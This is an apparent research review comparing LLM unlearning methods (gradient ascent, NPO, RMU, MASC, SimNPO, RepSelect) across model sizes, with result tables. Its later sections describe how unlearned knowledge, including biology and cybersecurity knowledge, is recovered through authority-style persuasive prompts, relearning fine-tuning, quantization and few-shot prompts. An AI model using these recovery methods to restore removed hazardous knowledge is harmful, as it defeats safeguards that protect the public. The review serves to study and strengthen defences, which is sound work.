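| Retain recall, GA on 10% of facts | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 12.9% | 34.1% | 98.9% |
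| After removing rare facts | 5.6% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| After removing popular facts | 7.7% | 8.8% | 40.9% |
| Gap in points (rare minus popular) | −2.1 | 4.5 | 45.8 |

The gap goes from slightly negative to very large, but the 1B model had only 13 points of recall to lose, so dividing by the starting recall is fairer. The 1B, 3B and 8B models kept 43%, 39% and 88% of their original retain recall after GA on rare facts, and 60%, 26% and 41% after GA on popular facts. The gap still grows with model size, from −16 to 13 to 46 points.

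However, the gap grows this way only with GA. With GradDiff and RMU, retain recall differed by at most three points at every size, depending on which kind of fact was unlearned. With NPO, the gap was about ten points at both 3B and 8B, which is a larger share of what the 3B model knew. Borisiuk and colleagues write that the popularity effect becomes more pronounced with scale, but they used one random seed and only the 8B model had learned the benchmark.

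### How close the 8B model was to collapse

The gap also depends on how many facts GA has to remove. These are GA's scores on the 8B model, again with the forget set first.

| Share of facts removed | Rare | Popular |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| 10% | 63 / 87 | 19 / 41 |
| 15% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

At 5% GA did almost nothing, and at 15% it destroyed both sets of facts. A larger forget set means more training steps per epoch if the batch size stays the same, so these runs probably show the same collapse at three different stages. At 10%, GA on popular facts was further into the collapse. The 46-point gap was measured at that stage, which a model of another size could reach earlier or later.

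The learning rate also affects when GA collapses. When GA targeted 15% of the facts, all of them rare, a rate of 10⁻⁵ left 94% recall of those facts and 99% retain recall. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, both fell below 4%. The 8B model is twice as wide as the 1B model, so the width rule from pretraining would halve its learning rate. That rule doesn't apply directly to LoRA, but a twofold change in learning rate was enough to cause the collapse here.

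GA also had a better setting than the one in the main comparison. When removing the most popular 15% of facts at 10⁻⁵, it halved recall of those facts and kept 84% of retain recall.

GradDiff looks useless on popular facts in the main table, yet the retain weight explains most of that.

| Retain weight (8B, 10% of facts, popular) | Forget recall | Retain recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 54% |
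| 0.2 | 38% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 100% |

The main run ended at 99.8% and 99.0%, which suggests it used a weight of 0.6 or more. At a weight of 0.2, GradDiff comes close to NPO's 41% and 83%, the result that led Borisiuk and colleagues to recommend NPO on popular facts. The difference between the two methods on this task therefore comes largely from one setting. Borisiuk and colleagues did not repeat the sweep on the 1B or 3B model.

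### Gemma 7B under the same settings

Borisiuk and colleagues applied the same settings to Gemma 7B, a Google model, for the 10% forget sets. GA gave these changes in recall.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Popular facts, forget set | 100% → 19% | 91% → 85% |
| Popular facts, retain set | 99% → 41% | 50% → 50% |
| Rare facts, forget set | 97% → 63% | 46% → 25% |
| Rare facts, retain set | 99% → 87% | 50% → 40% |

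On popular facts, GA severely damaged Llama and barely affected Gemma. GradDiff and NPO also left Gemma's recall of these facts at 87% or above. Borisiuk and colleagues take the Gemma results as support for their finding that popular facts are harder to remove in both families. But the settings need to be gentler for Llama and stronger for Gemma. Gemma had also learned only half of the retain facts in fine-tuning, so the two models had different starting points.

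Gemma is not generally resistant to GA. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by the same four researchers on questions about cities. Despite a lower learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a forget set of only 482 facts, GA cut the fine-tuned Gemma's recall of popular facts from 99% to 0% and its retain recall from 92% to 32%. This time the fine-tuned Llama 8B collapsed less than Gemma, with recall of popular facts falling from 94% to 21% and retain recall ending at 73%. As the learning rate rose, Gemma's recall dropped from nearly full to zero within a narrow range, so a small change in conditions could determine whether it collapses.

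Recall also changed in opposite directions in the two models without the fine-tuning step. For popular facts known only from pretraining, GA reduced Gemma's recall from 70% to 3%, while Llama's rose from 77% to 92%. An AI judge rated Llama's answers less accurate than before, so the rise may partly reflect a change in wording.

How a model learned the facts can affect unlearning as much as the choice of model. NPO reduced Llama 8B's recall of popular facts to 36% after LoRA fine-tuning, but when all the weights had been fine-tuned, recall was still 99.7% after NPO at the same rate.

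*ShadowBench* (2026) also reports different effects of GA on two 8B models. GA lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.31 to 0.27 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.29 to 0.10 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perplexity on the benchmark's utility check rose from 5 to 13 on Qwen and from 5 to 58 on Llama. Qwen3 is a reasoning model and Llama 3 is not, another difference that a comparison by parameter count would miss.

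### Vision-language models from 2B to 13B

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on the profiles of 60 invented people. Each profile combined images, such as faces and fingerprints, with written details. They then tried to make the models forget five of those people.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to ten epochs and stopped when it no longer improved. This avoids the weakest point of the UNLamb comparison, in which Borisiuk and colleagues used five epochs for every size. After fine-tuning, all six models answered 98.6% of the questions about the five people's attributes, such as an address or ID number, and at least 99.7% of those about everyone else.

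For GA, GradDiff and NPO, Sun and colleagues used one epoch, a batch size of one and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on every model. The table gives accuracy on attribute questions after unlearning, for the five people and then for the other 55.

| Model | GA | GradDiff | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95 / 97 | 45 / 73 | 85 / 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87 / 99 | 80 / 89 | 97 / 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 99 | 78 / 82 | 97 / 100 |
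| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55 / 66 | 83 / 99 | 68 / 84 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 58 / 90 | 90 / 99 | 98 / 100 |

GA, GradDiff and NPO all had more effect on LLaVA-1.5-13B than on the 7B version. GA did almost nothing to the 7B model, but on the 13B model it removed nearly half of the targeted answers and a third of the answers that the model should have kept. In the Qwen family, GradDiff and NPO had the most effect on the smallest model, and GA on the middle one. The LLaVA results alone suggest that larger models need a lower learning rate, but the Qwen results for GradDiff and NPO suggest the opposite.

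Model size doesn't explain the damage at 13B either. Under GA, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision lost nearly as many targeted answers as LLaVA-1.5-13B, but it kept 90% accuracy on people who weren't targeted, while LLaVA-1.5-13B kept 66%.

Sun and colleagues base their conclusion about scale on MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights most tied to the forget data. With the same settings, the version that edits the language part of the model left both LLaVA models with 42% accuracy on the five people to be forgotten and about 94.5% on everyone else. However, when the question gave a detail or document and asked whose it was, the 13B model still answered 22% correctly, compared with 12% for the 7B. In the Qwen family, the same method left 45% accuracy on attributes at 4B and 14% at 8B, while accuracy on the other people dropped from 94% to 64%. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither the direction nor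 the size of the scale effect carries over between architectures.

GA's forgetting was also narrower than the attribute scores suggest. LLaVA-1.5-13B identified the five people from their details 68% of the time both before and after GA. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the rate rose from 56% to 75% after GA.

### What a fixed recipe can test

The two studies tested whether settings transfer between model sizes, and in most cases they did not. The studies can't show whether a method would work at each size after retuning. With a higher learning rate, GA might remove the five people cleanly from LLaVA-1.5-7B, or it might damage the model as it did the 13B version. The experiment has no run that would distinguish these outcomes.

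The problem affects any claim that unlearning gets harder or easier with model size. Borisiuk and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models struggle more to forget popular facts, but in their discussion they write that unlearning is most effective on models of at least 8B, the largest size they tried on the full benchmark. Both claims rest on the one Llama model that had learned the facts, at a learning rate that put GA close to collapse. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept more utility after unlearning.

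A fixed recipe is still useful as a warning that takes little compute. If a user copies settings from a 7B model and sees no forgetting at all, the learning rate is probably too low, which a second run can check. A fixed recipe is also the right test for anyone who plans to copy settings without a search, since they will be using one on their own model.

To compare the methods themselves, researchers would need to tune each one at every size, starting from models that know the facts equally well, and then compare forgetting at equal retention.

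The extra training is feasible at these sizes. One full UNLamb cycle took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU. Unlearning with all four methods took an hour and a half of that, and scoring the answers took nine hours. At that speed, testing three learning rates at each of three sizes would take about 14 hours of unlearning and over 80 hours of scoring. Testing on a sample of the retain set, such as the 500 questions in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, would cut most of the scoring time.

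## Unlearning fictitious facts across the Qwen2.5 family

A fixed recipe also gives every model the same amount of training, although one model may need far more than another to forget the same text. Di Gennaro and colleagues designed MASC (margin self-correction), which stops training once the model no longer strongly prefers the text it is meant to forget. They ran MASC and SimNPO on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and write that they know of no earlier systematic study of how model size affects unlearning.

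### The margin

MASC checks what the model still remembers one token at a time. The model receives the question and the true beginning of the answer. The code then compares the logit of the true next token with the logits of its strongest rivals, which on TOFU are the ten most likely other tokens. The difference is the margin:

$$m = z_{\text{true}} - \log \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{rivals}} e^{z_v}$$

Here $z$ is a logit, and the second term is a smoothed version of the highest rival logit. If only the true token and its rivals could come next, the true token would have probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin.

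Suppose the true token has a logit of 10 and three rivals have logits of 8, 7 and 7. The margin is 1.45 and the probability is 0.81. Di Gennaro and colleagues set the probability threshold on TOFU at 0.70, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85, so this token counts as remembered.

The forget loss applies only to tokens whose margin is above 0.60, which is slightly below the threshold, and it increases linearly with the margin. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens the model still prefers.

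The linear shape of the loss matters most for text the model has memorised strongly. If the loss penalised the probability instead, its gradient with respect to the margin would be $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 but only 0.001 at 0.999. It would therefore be smallest on the best-memorised tokens, and larger models probably have more of those.

### The stopping rule

A MASC run repeats these steps:

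1. The code draws a batch from the forget set and a batch from the retain set.
2. It computes the forget loss from the margins.
3. It computes a retain loss, which penalises any change from the original model's next-token predictions on the retain text.
4. It updates the model through LoRA.
5. At regular intervals, it takes 8 to 16 other forget texts and measures the share of their tokens that exceed the threshold.
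6. When that share falls to a chosen tolerance, the run ends and returns the current model.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also proved a limit on verbatim recall. If k tokens in an answer each have a probability at or below the threshold, the probability of the whole answer can't exceed the threshold raised to the power k. With a tolerance of 47.5%, at least 27 tokens of a 50-token answer must be at or below the threshold of 0.70, so the model reproduces the answer with a probability of at most 0.7²⁷, or about 7 in 100,000. They acknowledge that the limit covers only the exact wording. The stopping rule also averages over a few texts, so a single answer can still be well above the tolerance when the run ends.

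The rule gave fairly consistent run lengths on 7B models, but the settings behind it changed with the dataset.

| | TOFU | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Rivals compared | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Tolerance | 47.5% | 55% | 10% |
| Weight on the forget loss | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Steps before stopping (mean ± standard deviation) | 80 ± 7 | 69 ± 17 | 40 ± 0 |

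MASC therefore replaces a tuned number of steps with a tuned threshold and tolerance. This helps only if the threshold and tolerance are easier to reuse on the next model than the number of steps is.

Over five seeds on TOFU, the main forgetting score varied more than the number of steps, with a standard deviation of 23% of its mean compared with 8%. The run seems to stop at a point where a few steps make a large difference. When Di Gennaro and colleagues raised the number of rivals from 10 to 1,000, the run stopped after 74 steps instead of 82 and the forgetting score fell from 0.70 to 0.37. Some of that drop comes from the changed loss, since more rivals make the threshold easier to meet.

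The same rule may not work for other methods. After the same amount of forget text, the share of tokens over the threshold had fallen steadily under MASC but hardly moved under GradDiff and SimNPO. SimNPO normally runs about six times as long as MASC, though, so its share might have fallen later.

### Why a threshold might carry across sizes

The effect of a fixed number of steps depends on the learning rate, the size of the forget set and how well the model had learned the text. Even with model size held fixed, Di Gennaro and colleagues sometimes needed more epochs than recommended to reproduce a baseline's published results. A fixed activation length transfers even less well, because typical activations differ so much between models.

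Probabilities have the same scale in every model, so a token with a probability of 0.9 against its competitors is the clear favourite at both 0.5B and 7B. A model that memorised the text more strongly starts with more tokens over the threshold and trains for longer. MASC also doesn't require choosing an unlearn layer, which would be awkward in this family because the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has only 28.

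The tolerance is harder to transfer across model sizes. Any fluent model is confident about many tokens in an answer it has never seen, such as the second half of a name it has started or the "is" after "The author's name". These tokens exceed the threshold even when the model has no memory of the text, which is probably why the best tolerance on TOFU is as high as 47.5%. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so they may have more such tokens. If so, a tolerance chosen on a small model would push a large one past the point where it matches a retrained model. Di Gennaro and colleagues could check this by measuring the share of tokens over the threshold in a retrained model of each size.

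### RMU's near-failure at 7B

Before the scaling study, Di Gennaro and colleagues compared MASC with six other runs on TOFU's Forget10 task, using Llama-2-7B. Recall in this table is the overlap between the model's answer and the true one.

| Method | Recall of forgotten answers | Probability of forgotten answers | Utility | Seconds on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 | |
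| Retrained without the data | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.61 | |
| GA | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 307 |
| GradDiff | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 907 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 856 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 983 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 305 |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 542 |
| MASC | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 88 |

RMU barely changed the model. Di Gennaro and colleagues took the settings for each rival method from its paper and released code, but don't list the layer or coefficient they used for RMU. On MUSE Books, also with a 7B model, RMU cut verbatim recall from 99.7 to 11.1, below the retrained model's 14.5, and preserved most of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Because RMU can fail on one task and work on another at the same size, a failure at 70B is hard to attribute to size alone. TOFU's questions about different authors are worded similarly, and RMU has struggled before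 when forget and retain texts share wording.

MASC reached roughly the retrained model's recall in under 90 seconds, but no method passed TOFU's statistical test against the retrained model. MASC had the highest forget quality, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is far below the 0.05 cut-off. It did less well on MUSE News, where knowledge of the retain set fell from 55 to 23, while NPO with a retain loss kept 44.

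### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

The scaling study used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned each on all of TOFU's fictitious authors, then unlearned with MASC or SimNPO. They averaged the scores over several random seeds but don't say how many for this study. They list only one MASC configuration for TOFU, so all four models probably shared it. They give no SimNPO settings by model size.

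They fitted a power law to each score, $s = C N^{a}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $a$ is the exponent. After fine-tuning, the exponent was 0.269 for recall on the original questions and 0.111 for recall on reworded questions. These exponents imply that a 14-fold increase in size, from 0.5B to 7B, doubles recall on the original questions and raises recall on reworded questions by a third. The 7B model scored close to the maximum of 1 on the original questions, so the 0.5B model must have scored about 0.5.

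After unlearning, recall was about the same at every model size, and utility rose with size. The last two columns of this table show the fitted curves' values for the smallest and largest models.

| Score after unlearning | Method | Exponent | R² | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original questions | SimNPO | −0.004 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | MASC | 0.018 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Recall, reworded questions | SimNPO | 0.019 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
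| | MASC | −0.041 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Utility | SimNPO | 0.149 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| | MASC | 0.157 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Recall varied little between model sizes, despite its low R² values. R² is the share of the variation between sizes that the curve explains, so it can be low even when the total variation is small. The slopes and R² values together imply that recall typically differed from its average by under 1% with SimNPO on the original questions, and by about 7% in the most variable case, MASC on the reworded questions.

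This is the best evidence so far that settings transfer across model sizes, assuming the models shared their settings. Krishnan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models needed a lower learning rate, but they worked with much smaller models overall and didn't use MASC.

MASC's lead over SimNPO did not carry over from Llama-2-7B to Qwen. On Llama, MASC left much lower recall than SimNPO (0.37 against 0.65) and more utility. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods were within 0.03 of each other on exact recall and utility, and MASC was clearly ahead only on reworded questions. SimNPO's forgetting also stayed level across model sizes without a stopping rule, so the rule isn't needed for that.

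### How far the conclusion holds

Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models do better mainly on the utility side of the trade-off. Their reported scores support this, but the scores may not measure the same thing at each model size.

A recall of about 0.4 may only reflect fluent wrong answers. The retrained Llama-2-7B, which was never trained on the facts, also scored 0.40, because an answer such as "The author's name is" followed by the wrong name still matches most of the words in the correct answer. If every model ends near that score, recall can't show whether some retain more of the facts than others.

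The floor may also depend on size. Before fine-tuning, the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models scored 0.20, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.43 on the original questions. The 7B model ended slightly below its initial score, while the 0.5B model ended at almost twice its own, which suggests that the smaller model forgot less completely. Part of the 0.5B model's increase is probably because fine-tuning taught it the style of the answers, and only a retrained 0.5B model could separate this effect from incomplete forgetting.

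The rise in utility has a similar problem, because Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report each model size's utility before unlearning. Larger models know more and learned the retain authors better, so they would probably score higher even without unlearning. Their higher utility after unlearning therefore doesn't show that they lose less of it.

The study also covers a narrow range of sizes, omitting the 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. Extending the fitted curves to 72B gives a utility of about 0.87, well above the 0.63 that Llama-2-7B scored before any unlearning, so growth in utility probably slows somewhere beyond 7B. MASC would add little compute to a larger study, but fine-tuning each model and retraining one without the forget set would add much more.

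Another limit is that the models learned these invented facts in a short fine-tuning run. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk and colleagues compared such facts with ones that Llama-3.1-8B knew from pretraining. They applied GA to rare facts about cities at one learning rate. When the model was first fine-tuned on the facts, GA lowered recall of the targeted facts from 99% to 35% and retain recall from 99% to 93%. Without fine-tuning, GA lowered targeted recall from 69% to 48% and retain recall from 87% to 72%. The drop in targeted recall was three times as large in the fine-tuned model, and the drop in retain recall was less than half as large, so results on TOFU may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

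Di Gennaro and colleagues ran no relearning test at any size. Their only robustness test was 4-bit quantization of 7B models on MUSE. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory and can bring back unlearned text. On the Harry Potter books, it raised verbatim recall from 0 to 71 after SimNPO, while recall after MASC stayed at 0.9. On the news articles, recall rose from 8 to 38 after SimNPO and from 1 to 6 after MASC. The SimNPO models in the scaling study could therefore retain easily recoverable knowledge that their scores don't reflect, and the amount could differ between sizes.

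MASC may do worse under relearning than under quantization. At a threshold of 0.70, the true token can still be the model's first choice, and the loss stops pushing a token down once it is just below the threshold. A little fine-tuning might therefore restore the answers. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) studies this weakness using a nearly identical margin, with only the strongest rival, and says that unlearning "routinely fails" to survive relearning. Its remedy includes a forget loss that doesn't fade out as MASC's does.

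### Why the Llama 3 study points the other way

Borisiuk and colleagues concluded from UNLamb that popular facts are harder to unlearn in larger models. Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree, and the disagreement partly disappears when both use the same measure.

Di Gennaro and colleagues compare final scores, while Borisiuk and colleagues compare the damage from removing popular facts with the damage from removing rare ones. The Llama 3 models follow the Qwen pattern when judged by final score. Even after GA on popular facts, retain recall was highest in the 8B model because it had started so much higher. In both studies, the small models knew less before unlearning, which lowers their final scores regardless of how unlearning affects them.

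The kind of fact also matters. TOFU's fictitious authors do not appear thousands of times in any model's pretraining data, so facts about them resemble UNLamb's rare facts more than its popular ones. After GA on rare facts, the 8B Llama kept a larger share of its retain recall than the smaller models did, which agrees with the Qwen result. The UNLamb results that conflict with it are for popular facts, which the Qwen study did not include.

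The choice of method probably explains most of what remains. The gap between rare and popular facts grew steadily with model size only under GA, which had brought the 8B model close to collapse. SimNPO and MASC are much less likely to cause collapse because their updates on the forget set weaken or stop.

The model family seems a less likely cause. Borisiuk and colleagues found in *Anatomy of Unlearning* that Qwen2.5-7B responded much as Llama-3.1-8B did. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives NPO results for Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B and 8B in two sets of runs. In one, utility rose with size (0.45, 0.50 and 0.61) while the memorisation score, where higher is better, hardly changed (0.52, 0.52 and 0.54), as on Qwen. In the other, utility rose less (0.59, 0.67 and 0.65) and the memorisation score got worse with size (0.43, 0.41 and 0.36). The same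 method and family can therefore produce either pattern, depending on the run conditions.

Running SimNPO on UNLamb's popular facts at all three Llama sizes would test the explanation. If the models started with equal knowledge of the facts and the 8B model was still damaged more than the smaller ones, the cause would be the popularity of the facts rather than GA.

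## Recovery of unlearned knowledge as models grow

Di Gennaro and colleagues measured forgetting at four model sizes but did not try to reverse it. Two models can score equally low after unlearning and still differ in how much unlearned knowledge an attacker can recover, so robustness needs a separate comparison across sizes. Some researchers test robustness by rewording the questions, which leaves the model unchanged, and others by relearning.

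### Persuasive prompts on four models

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, reworded questions for OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. They made each model unlearn the Harry Potter books and, separately, facts about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010.

Shah and colleagues used two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the earlier paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with the same retain loss as Wang and colleagues' KL method. Shah and colleagues list one set of training values, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, three epochs and, for GA+KL, a retain weight of 0.1. The study therefore also tests a fixed recipe, except that they downloaded a Llama-2-7B already trained with WHP to forget Harry Potter.

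For each subject they wrote or borrowed 300 direct questions, and GPT-4 turned each one into an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority. An authority prompt might address the model as a school official and ask it to confirm which house a character belonged to. Three AI judges then rated how factual each answer was. Relative recovery compares the authority prompts with the direct ones:

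$$\text{relative recovery} = \frac{\text{recall with authority prompts} - \text{recall with direct prompts}}{\text{recall with direct prompts}}$$

The table gives recall after unlearning, in per cent, with direct prompts before the arrow and authority prompts after it.

| Subject, method | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | 7.0 → 13.7 | 11.7 → 12.7 | 25.3 → 37.0 | 23.7 → 18.3 |
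| Harry Potter, GA+KL | 4.3 → 20.7 | 9.0 → 25.3 | 16.0 → 33.0 | 16.0 → 31.7 |
| Senators, WHP | 6.0 → 5.7 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 38.0 → 43.0 | 30.3 → 48.7 |
| Senators, GA+KL | 4.7 → 9.7 | 6.0 → 19.3 | 20.0 → 34.0 | 19.7 → 36.3 |

Shah and colleagues correlated relative recovery with the logarithm of the parameter count. The last column below repeats the calculation using the gain in percentage points instead.

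| Subject, method | r, relative recovery | p-value | r, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | −0.92 | 0.08 | −0.51 |
| Harry Potter, GA+KL | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| Senators, WHP | +0.87 | 0.13 | +0.83 |
| Senators, GA+KL | −0.12 | 0.88 | +0.99 |

By Shah and colleagues' measure, larger models recovered less about Harry Potter under both methods and more about senators under WHP. Each of the four correlations is based on four models, so r has to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only one is. Four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 19% of the time. Shah and colleagues call the other three correlations suggestive.

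The one significant result also depends on defining recovery relative to each model's recall when asked directly. Under GA+KL, authority prompts raised recall of Harry Potter by 16 to 17 points at every size. This is a much larger proportional gain for the 2.7B model, which started at 4.3%, than for the 13B model, which started at 16%. The correlation of −0.96 therefore mostly reflects how much the models still recalled when asked directly. The 2.7B model's starting recall is also only 13 correct answers out of 300, and three more would have cut its relative recovery from 377% to 288%.

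In percentage points, the clearest trend is the opposite. Larger models regained more facts about senators after GA+KL, from 5 points at 2.7B to 17 at 13B, a trend that relative recovery does not show. Neither measure is obviously the right one. For privacy, if the concern is how many facts leak, the relevant measure is recall itself, and by that measure both larger Llama models leaked far more about senators than the two smaller models did.

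### What else differed between the four models

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, but after WHP, Llama-2-7B answered 6% of the direct questions about senators and Llama-3.1-8B answered 38%. The model's generation, and so its training data, made more difference here than nearly doubling its size from 7B to 13B. The smallest model is also the only one from the OPT family, so any trend that depends on it could be due to the family rather than size.

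Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B make a cleaner comparison. From 7B to 13B, the gain from authority prompts for Harry Potter fell from 1 point to −5 under WHP and stayed at about 16 under GA+KL. For senators, it rose from 2 points to 18 under WHP and from 13 to 17 under GA+KL. The senator results match the overall pattern, but the Harry Potter comparison under WHP involves the downloaded model.

The 18-point jump is partly due to a failure to unlearn. WHP lowered recall of the senators by 30 points on OPT-2.7B, 29 on Llama-2-7B, 8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 5 on Llama-2-13B. The 13B model had 55.5% recall across its prompts before unlearning and 50.6% afterwards, so a persuasive prompt had little to recover. GA+KL lowered recall on the same model by 27 points. WHP might also have worked on the 13B model with a learning rate or number of epochs chosen for it.

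Relative recovery also doesn't control for prompt wording. Authority prompts tend to name more people and places, and before unlearning, the models recalled more when a prompt named well-connected ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from better prompts, which would help any model. The judges rated the share of each response that was "objectively verifiable", so a model could score higher by repeating true details from the prompt.

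Shah and colleagues' main result, on what they call entanglement, held at every model size. They scored each prompt by the people, places and events it names, giving more weight to those close to the subject's central figures in a network of co-mentions. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts got more factual answers (r between 0.39 and 0.51). WHP weakened this correlation, and GA+KL reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject (r between −0.14 and −0.25). This difference between the methods transferred from 2.7B to 13B even though the amount recovered did not follow a stable trend.

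In a regression on all 28,800 answers, larger models also gave more factual answers (a coefficient of 0.42 on the logarithm of size, p below 0.001). The p-value is so small because there are many answers, but they come from only four models. The data also include answers from before unlearning, when the larger models probably knew more anyway.

### Relearning on an 8B, a 9B and a mixture-of-experts model

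Fine-tuning is usually a stronger attack than rewording, and it is the one that matters for models with public weights. Sondej and colleagues designed RepSelect to resist fine-tuning and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

RepSelect is based on a diagnosis of why relearning works. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. The directions with the most variation, called the top principal components, carry content that forget text shares with ordinary text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions on biology forget text also accounted for 36% of the variation on retain text. Sondej and colleagues measured how much of the weight update they analysed fell in those 50 directions for different training runs. The share was 34% for an attacker's fine-tuning, 33–41% for four existing unlearning methods, and 6% for RepSelect. Fine-tuning on related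 text would therefore tend to undo the changes that ordinary unlearning makes.

A RepSelect run avoids these directions as follows:

1. A temporary LoRA adapter trains on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly.
2. The code passes over the forget set once and adds up the gradients for gradient ascent without changing the model.
3. It finds the 512 strongest directions in that total and shrinks the update along each of them, the strongest most.
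4. It applies the update in a single step and discards the adapter.

In the biology test, Sondej and colleagues unlearned paraphrases of 189 questions. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on 282 sentences paraphrasing about half of these questions, and the evaluation used the other 95. Because the attacker never trains on the tested facts, a rise in their probability suggests that the model still held them. The animal cruelty test used 371 examples for unlearning, another 371 for the attack and 128 for evaluation.

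Sondej and colleagues report the highest probability the unwanted answer reaches during the attack. This probability is a per-token average, so small differences compound over a long answer.

| Model, target | Original model, before attack | RepSelect, before attack | RepSelect, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
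| Llama-3.1-8B, animal cruelty | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal cruelty | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

On biology, both models ended at nearly the same probability, but that was about a fifth of the original value for Llama and half for Qwen. The amount of unlearning that survived therefore differed considerably between two models only one billion parameters apart. On animal cruelty, both ended above the original model's starting level. The same fine-tuning also raises the original model's probability, so RepSelect kept some advantage, around 13% according to Sondej and colleagues.

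The older methods removed less knowledge, so relearning had less to restore. In a separate set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, NPO lowered the biology probability from 16.0% to 13.7%, and relearning raised it to 14.8%, while the original model reached 16.8% under the same attack. With RepSelect, relearning raised the probability from 2.0% to 3.8%. Measuring only the rise after relearning can make NPO look robust, because it had removed so little. In another NPO run on this model, putting five example questions in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised accuracy from 14% to 51%, about the same as the original model. The corresponding accuracy for RepSelect was 0.1%.

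RepSelect's advantage was much smaller when the model had to write an answer itself than when measured by token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between written and correct answers after relearning was 16.9% for RepSelect, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 28.3% for the original model. Some overlap comes from common words, so the target is above zero.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite is harder to place in a comparison by size because it has the most total parameters (15.7B) but the fewest active per token (2.4B). Across all three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did (median 10). The ranking of methods therefore carried over to a mixture-of-experts model, but the settings did not. RepSelect needed steps 30 to 100 times larger on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, and Sondej and colleagues raised the whole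 search range a hundredfold. Copying the dense settings would probably have produced almost no unlearning.

Sondej and colleagues tuned every method on the scores they report, which inflates all the results. Most competing methods barely unlearned anything in the median trial, so the ranking did not depend on picking the best trials.

### The same weakness in a second study

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearned Llama-3.1-8B on a whole forget set, fine-tuned it on 80% of that set and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for RMU and for their strongest combination, which keeps both the loss and the gradient away from the dominant directions. "Years" contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

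| Knowledge removed | Original | RMU: unlearned → relearned | Strongest combination: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Relearning restored 90% of the accuracy lost to RMU on cybersecurity, 62% on biology and 88% on dates. RMU had also lowered MMLU by 8 to 20 points, much more than in Li and colleagues' runs, so the unlearning was unusually damaging but still easy to reverse. The strongest combination lost at most 1.3 points on MMLU.

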